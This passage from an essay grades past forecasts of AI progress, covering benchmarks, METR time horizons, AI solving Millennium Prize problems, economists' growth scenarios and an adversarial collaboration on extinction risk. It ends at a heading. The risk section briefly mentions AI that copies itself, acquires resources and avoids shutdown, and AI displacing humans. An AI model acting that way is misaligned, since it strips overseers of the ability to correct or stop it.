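| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
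| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

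Todd expected more progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel, so the typical panelist's forecast was even further off than his. The AI Digest's participants had predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, with more evidence, most of LEAP's panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The people who built the test were surprised too. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the feeling when FrontierMath launched was that it would be safe for years, with no AI scoring above 5%. Within months, models scored between 10% and 25%.

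LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI systems had already reached the score that the median expert in it forecast for the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard set then had only 15 problems. Each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so they missed by three. That is still a clear underestimate, but a single lucky solution could move the score by nearly seven percentage points.

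METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI can handle. An 80% horizon of three hours means the AI succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours, almost the same as the experts'. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted about six hours, which seemed on track in October.

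### Mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous unsolved questions. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved another, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem*, reports that the agents had an answer after 88 hours. On 6 October the company released papers solving hundreds of other open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 papers. OpenAI also proved half of the Yang–Mills problem that month, but MathWorld lists the other half, the "mass gap", as open.

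Here is what people had expected.

| Who | When | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI can solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | In 27 years, about 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus users | From October 2024 | AI alone solves a Millennium problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
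| LEAP's experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% |

The researchers' dates in AI Impacts' surveys were the furthest out. VentureBeat reported the 27-year estimate from the 2023 survey, and Todd reported the estimate of about 2054 from the survey a year later. After another year of rapid progress, researchers expected a slightly longer wait, and they were wrong by almost three decades. AI Impacts' loose definition of "feasible" in 2023 made the milestone easier to reach, so the wording doesn't excuse their error.

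Wording matters more for the other forecasts. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept the solution, before the institute awards a prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many panelists who gave low chances argued that these rules made the earlier dates almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. Those panelists may have forecast the progress of mathematics more accurately than their low probabilities would indicate. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) also can't resolve until a journal has published a proof.

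But the panel's written reasons show that many members did doubt AI's ability. They thought that solving a Millennium problem would take deep new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One mathematician contrasted Olympiad problems, which gifted teenagers solve in an afternoon, with Millennium problems, which can take up whole careers. Others pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

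That last argument fits the median forecast surprisingly well. If solutions arrive at random at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/25)

From September 2025 this gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60%. Up to 2030, experts gave AI about the same chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem as the historical rate implies for anyone solving one. Few of them can have made this calculation, and they disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. But the median is what you would expect from people who thought AI would hardly change how fast mathematicians solve their hardest problems.

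The panelists who gave high chances often relied on statements by a company leader. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do it within a year or a year and a half. Sceptical panelists ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis was right about the problem and about two months early on the date, though a rival company solved it first. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a similar prediction in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

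Mathematicians seem to have been as surprised as forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the October results was "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned that two unrelated proofs used one of his favourite tricks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have called AI solving Millennium problems a sign that it was time to panic.

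One earlier forecast looks better. Around the end of 2024, 225 people on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. But the question was only about whether AI would get there first, so someone who expected that to happen in 2060 could have given the same answer.

### How the groups compare

Todd ranks the groups by how well they foresaw the 18 months to October 2026. He puts company leaders first. They were a little too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. AI experts underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters and the general public underestimated it more. Todd places himself ahead of most forecasters, though he also underestimated the pace.

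He is scoring forecasts that include his own. In March 2025 he argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI also supports his earlier argument. To his credit, he reports his failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and they are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, on which bullish forecasters did well.

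The ranking of experts above superforecasters is less certain than the rest of the ranking. In LEAP's surveys the two groups usually make similar forecasts, and the institute found that where they differ, experts tend to expect more progress. In spring 2026, however, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and experts not until 2030. The two groups gave almost the same probability of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. The best evidence for ranking experts higher is still the 2022 tournament, where they assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters to the benchmark results that occurred.

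The gap between company leaders and everyone else is much larger. LEAP's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. AI capabilities have since moved closer to what the leaders predicted.

### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by mid-August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be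 smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

This seems to contradict Todd, since three of the four failures came from the company leaders he ranks highest. The conflict arises partly because the website marks predictions only as right or wrong. Suppose a leader says that something will happen in 2025, a superforecaster says 2030, and it happens in 2026. The leader's prediction is marked wrong, and in 2025 the superforecaster looks more accurate, but the leader was off by one year and the superforecaster by four. The website also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most of what the same people say.

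Hinton made a different kind of mistake. He predicted the fate of an occupation, which depends only partly on how well AI reads scans, and radiologists still have jobs five years after his deadline. Most forecasters, including Todd, have been more careful about the economy and expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd reports that there hasn't been one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is the best-documented case of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of actual progress relative to each of the scenario's quantitative predictions. If the scenario had AI making a gain in 12 months and it took 18, the pace is 67%. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%,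 but they trust that figure less. By July, more data had raised their preferred estimate to about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70–90%.

The forecasters graded their own scenario, but it contained specific numbers that outsiders can check. It described what they considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so they roughly expected events to run somewhat behind it. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

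### Why forecasts of capabilities were usually too low

Todd first attributes his errors to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the previous year's faster pace or return to the older, slower one. He often forecast a pace between the two, but AI kept improving at the faster one. His approach was reasonable, because unusually fast growth often fades, and forecasters who always extrapolate the latest acceleration will sometimes be badly wrong.

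LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizon suggest that the panel expected an even sharper slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. But the same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies doubling only about every two and a half to three years after December. This comparison is rough because it joins medians from separate questions. The experts may have known of obstacles that would slow progress that much, or they may have had no clear trend in mind and picked dates that sounded sensible.

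Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. If benchmark scores double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks tiny. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, whereas doubling the score every half-year gives 32%.

Scores can't double for ever, because they stop at 100%. A common way to allow for this is to assume that the odds of solving a problem, rather than the score itself, grow at a steady rate:

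ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *s* is the score as a fraction, *t* is time, *a* sets the starting level and *b* the speed. FrontierMath's best score went from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds rose about 34-fold. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for nine more months, the score would have reached about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. If the score had instead kept gaining percentage points at the 2025 rate, it would have reached only 70%.

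A forecaster using the curve still has to choose a starting point. The best score at the start of 2025 was 2% before o3 and 24% after it. The same formula predicts only 55% for September 2026 if it starts from 24%. The starting point mattered more here than the choice between a curve and a straight line, and forecasters at the time had no firm rule for choosing it.

Other errors had causes specific to one question, such as the idea that companies would hide their hacking scores, or the outdated revenue figure. In mathematics, Todd and many of LEAP's panelists had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. Such a gap would have made high benchmark scores poor evidence of research ability, so the results of autumn 2026 weaken a common reason for discounting benchmarks, at least in a subject where computers can check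 the answers.

### One mistake or many

The many underestimates are weaker evidence of bias than their number suggests, because most of these results, like the benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament, depend on how quickly the best models improve. A forecaster who is equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question has about a one in a thousand chance of guessing too low on all ten of a set of unrelated questions, but a one in two chance if one underlying trend decides all ten.

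Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of them. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is about 1.2. The correlation for these forecasts is probably high, but nobody has measured it, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

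Forecasters can also miss some outcomes and still be well calibrated. Of the five formal forecasts Todd scored, three outcomes fell within his stated range and two showed much faster progress. LEAP usually asks forecasters for a range they think has an even chance of containing the answer. If Todd means those ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect two or three hits out of five. A panel that answers dozens of questions about AI should also see some events happen that it thought unlikely.

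*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that some experts deny there is any problem to explain. The argument from correlation partly supports them, because it is a good reason not to count each benchmark as a separate failure. It is less reassuring about timelines, because even if forecasters got only the speed of AI progress wrong, that is what matters most for the date of AGI.

Forecasters also kept making these errors after seeing how earlier forecasts had turned out. In 2022, both groups in the existential-risk tournament expected too little progress by 2025. LEAP's experts underestimated progress in coding in late 2025 and METR's time horizon in spring 2026. That summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance to an event that happened within months. These forecasts were made months or years apart, so they are closer to independent than ten questions asked on the same day.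 The AI Digest's participants are the main exception, since their median benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. Forecasters probably do tend to underestimate AI progress, but the evidence consists of a few separate failures rather than dozens.

However, simply moving every forecast earlier would be a mistake. That correction comes from years when progress sped up, and it would make forecasts worse if progress slowed down, for example because companies could no longer afford to increase their computing power so quickly.

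### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute describes how one leading system, Cassi, works. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce a final probability.

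AI forecasting systems improved quickly during 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's comparisons, found that professional forecasters were still ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* then estimated that the best systems scored about 31 on a scale where top professionals scored 36, and predicted that they would match the professionals in about six months. By November, Alexander reported that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind.

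Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the human forecasts were not updated, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment had earlier pointed out that the resolved questions were mostly short-term and had plenty of data, which suits AI. These are fair objections to the claim that AI beats superforecasters at their best, but they do little to show that an ordinary user would get a better answer elsewhere. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

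About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, such as how a new policy would affect crime, than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought that the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Predicting what a policy would cause is harder still, because nobody can rerun history without it. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

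AI systems that forecast ordinary questions well have not shown the same skill in forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that every year the top AI forecasters, like the top human ones, have underestimated how fast AI would advance. Both gave a 5% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI forecasters learn largely from what people have written and search the same news as human forecasters, so they may rely on the same past trends and share the same doubts about new ideas. If so, their agreement with human experts about when AGI will arrive adds little evidence that the date is right.

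## Whether skill at forecasting capabilities carries over to outcomes

People who forecast AI's abilities well tend to be taken seriously when they predict its effects on the world. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's scenario, opens by discussing a 2021 essay in which the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted the next five years. The blogger jokes that Kokotajlo got it all right, then lists a few misses. The implied argument is that Kokotajlo's warnings about the technology's consequences deserve attention because he foresaw so much of its development.

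To see what this argument assumes, it helps to split an outcome forecast in two. If *L* is the level that AI reaches, then

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | *L*) × P(*L*)

where the sum covers every possible level. A good record on benchmarks is evidence that someone can estimate P(*L*), the chance of each level. P(outcome | *L*), the chance of the outcome once AI has reached that level, depends on how businesses, voters, governments and the AI systems themselves behave. Someone could be excellent at estimating the first and hopeless at the second.

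### From test scores to consequences

Several steps separate a benchmark score from a change in the world, and with each step forecasters get less of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill.

| Step | What a forecaster has to predict | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores on a fixed test | Published results, usually within months |
| Capabilities | Whether AI can do the work that the test represents | Trials in real jobs, which are slower and harder to compare |
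| Adoption | Who uses AI, and for what | Sales figures and surveys |
| Economic effects | Growth, wages and employment | Official statistics, which also reflect everything else in the economy |
| Catastrophe or lasting benefit | What very advanced AI does to humanity | None, apart from experience with weaker AI |

Forecasters can go wrong at the first step, when they infer what AI can do at work from how it performs on tests. In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed but thought the answer hardly mattered, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, and such performance doesn't even show whether AI can replace workers.

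There is plenty of data on the economic effects of AI, but it supports few clear conclusions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews some early attempts to measure these effects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI. So someone who predicted in 2022 that young people would lose jobs because of AI still can't tell whether they were right.

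The available data may mislead forecasters about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Analysts can estimate the chance of a very deadly terrorist attack from the many smaller ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish such a trend. Any estimate based on those deaths would probably be very low, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

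### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring the two parts of an outcome forecast separately. The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous names. Reweighting the economists by experience and continent made little difference to the results.

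Participants first forecast the US economy as they actually expected it to develop. They then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
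- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios covered only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone used it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. AI has since gone from reviewing research literature to solving famous mathematical problems, so 38.6% already looks too high for mental work, though robots have further to go.

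The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029 if AI progress is slow, and by 3.3% a year if it is rapid. The recent average was 2.4%. The table gives economists' medians for some other measures.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030, slow | 2030, rapid | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
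| Annual growth in output per hour worked | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,046 | $87,000 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

The 4.2 percentage point difference in the top row for 2050 is about 11 million of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs. Economists still expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed.

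These would be large changes, but all of them have precedents. Americans' participation in the labour force was last that low before women entered it in large numbers, and the economy grew faster than 3.5% a year after the Second World War. If AI progress is rapid, AI experts expect growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for economists and 4.0% for superforecasters. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed.

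Economists most often justified these modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Economists also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The comparison with electrification is weakest in the rapid scenario, because AI, unlike electric motors, could do much of the work of reorganising factories and offices around itself.

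Economic theory doesn't settle how much AI will affect growth. Acemoglu calculates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. The two estimates are for different levels of AI capability, so both could be right.

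### How much disagreement remains when the level of AI is fixed

Knowing the level of AI in advance would help less than one might expect. Averaging economists' growth forecasts for 2030, weighted by the chance they gave each scenario, yields

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

which matches their median forecast with no scenario specified. An economist who learned for certain that AI progress would be rapid would therefore raise a typical forecast from 2.5% to 3.3%, or by 0.8 points. But the middle half of economists' forecasts for that scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range twice as wide.

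Karger and colleagues made this comparison more formally to test a claim by Cunningham (2025) that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about the AI and not about the economics. They used a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then split each part into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them. To do this, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios.

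| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the level of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Finding out whether AI progress was rapid would remove only about 5% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth for 2030. The standard deviation of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, would fall on average from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. If progress turned out to be rapid, the standard deviation would rise to 1.98, because economists are least sure about growth in that case.

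The method somewhat overstates disagreement about economics because it combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%, and their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true share due to disagreement about effects is closer to 14% than 16%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Karger and colleagues add that two people may imagine quite different AI when they read "rapid", and that their sample may have missed the people in the industry who expect the most from AI.

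A more serious limitation is that the study measures economists' beliefs. If the economists are wrong, and rapid AI progress would make the economy grow by 30% a year, then the level of AI capability matters far more than they think, and people who can forecast it deserve more attention.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a small pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert saw a 20% chance that AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029, and the median superforecaster saw 8%. When asked to assume that AI had beaten human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But they disagreed about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below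 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster did not close that gap. Part of the gap may still reflect disagreement about capabilities, because most experts took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split.

Forecasts of AI capabilities matter more for some other outcomes. In July 2026 the think tank CFR published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few countries or companies to be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54% expected dozens. CFR suggests that the two groups disagree about the technology. If better AI keeps requiring more computing power, few will be able to afford to build it, but a breakthrough could make it cheap. Someone who could foresee which will happen would know a good deal about the balance of power in 2035.

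### Two months of argument about catastrophe

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction at the end of the 2022 tournament, and participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of that risk. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed, with fewer participants and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants.

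In an adversarial collaboration like this one, people who disagree help design the test of who is right. Participants read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

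| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's median. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The stalemate persisted even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could describe the other's arguments well. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of them said clearly that anyone had changed their beliefs.

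The two groups agreed about capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, their estimates of the risk once it exists are about 0.13% and 23%, so the concerned estimate is still about 170 times as high.

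They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, though predicting a break with history may take longer arguments than predicting more of the same.

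The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Several sceptics objected to that label, and one said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk".

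### Questions that might settle it

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 ideas. Neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI capabilities was a strong crux. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart, and could expect learning the answer to narrow that gap to 21.48 points, or by about 5%.

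Large reductions are unlikely for arithmetic reasons, so this result is not necessarily a failure. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities.

| | If testers find them (20%) | If they don't (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 45% | 20% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |
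| Gap | 42 points | 19.5 points | 24 points |

The gap after the result averages 24 points, the same as before. This always happens when both sides give the result the same probability, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. The gap can shrink on average only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the result is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes the related point that if one question could settle such a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

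The result could still matter a great deal once it is known. In the example, a finding of no problems would bring the two about 4.5 points closer, but most of the gap would remain. The institute also leaves open how far anyone should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 because its forecasts for 2030 were right.

### Kokotajlo's technical and political forecasts

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, offers a different kind of test, because one person forecast both the technology and its social effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares the two. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over everyone else.)

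More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then teams of AI agents. He expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to cover training costs of more than $100 million, and the largest training run of 2024 to take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. All of this was roughly right.

His main political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split between rival ideological groups, each with its own technology. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. The scenario had China centralizing its AI research by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete. Nardo describes the scenario's technical forecasts as roughly on track. That is generous, because Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had been slower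 than it predicted.

According to Nardo, Kokotajlo and others like him forecast capabilities well by taking steady trends seriously, even when those trends led to strange conclusions. But they can't use trends to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom the public will blame for lost jobs. Nardo argues that such questions increasingly determine how AI will turn out, so these forecasters' advantage is disappearing.

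However, some of Kokotajlo's forecasts about society were roughly right, and some of his technical and industrial ones were wrong. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that, if anything, he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, but he says that billions already do. He had also predicted no effect on economic growth by 2026, which roughly fits Todd's report of no large effect. He foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them two years too late. He was wrong to expect that new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024 and that AI agents would learn by playing video games.

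An independent review supports Nardo only weakly. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong. The reviewer had the impression that technical predictions did better than those about society, but spent only about an hour on the scoring and did not count the two kinds separately.

The comparison is also uneven because some of the predictions were harder than others. A separate internet for a coalition of religious conservatives is a much more specific prediction than "chatbots will improve", and specific predictions fail more often in any subject. A fair test would use many forecasters and compare capability and outcome forecasts of similar difficulty. Still, Kokotajlo foresaw the technology about as well as anyone and was wrong about some of its most feared effects, so skill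 at forecasting capabilities does not guarantee skill at forecasting outcomes. He predicted too much harm, but one person's errors are no reason to assume that other warnings are exaggerated.

### The case against using extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a guide to policy because they see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and think all three fail for AI.

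An insurer estimates a driver's risk by induction, from accidents involving similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

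Scientists can deduce the risk from large asteroids from a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur, and physicists can calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

The only remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgment. People may reasonably trust a forecaster who can't explain a number but has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record on other questions doesn't carry over. For example, nobody would believe a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also looked at the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their estimates, and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer. As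 might be expected of speculation, the estimates varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

One of their supporting arguments, that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, goes too far. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second is wrong only about rare events, and only slightly, so it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably who was better. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. A test with only rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If someone puts 1% on each of 300 unrelated disasters and 1% is right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a record of no disasters would suggest exaggeration.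 The alien example still applies, because a good record on floods and bank failures wouldn't show that someone can judge extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecasting record supports more forecasts of the same kind, so they accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably do so again. They would also like to see more forecasts of effects on jobs and military spending.

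### Policy without a number

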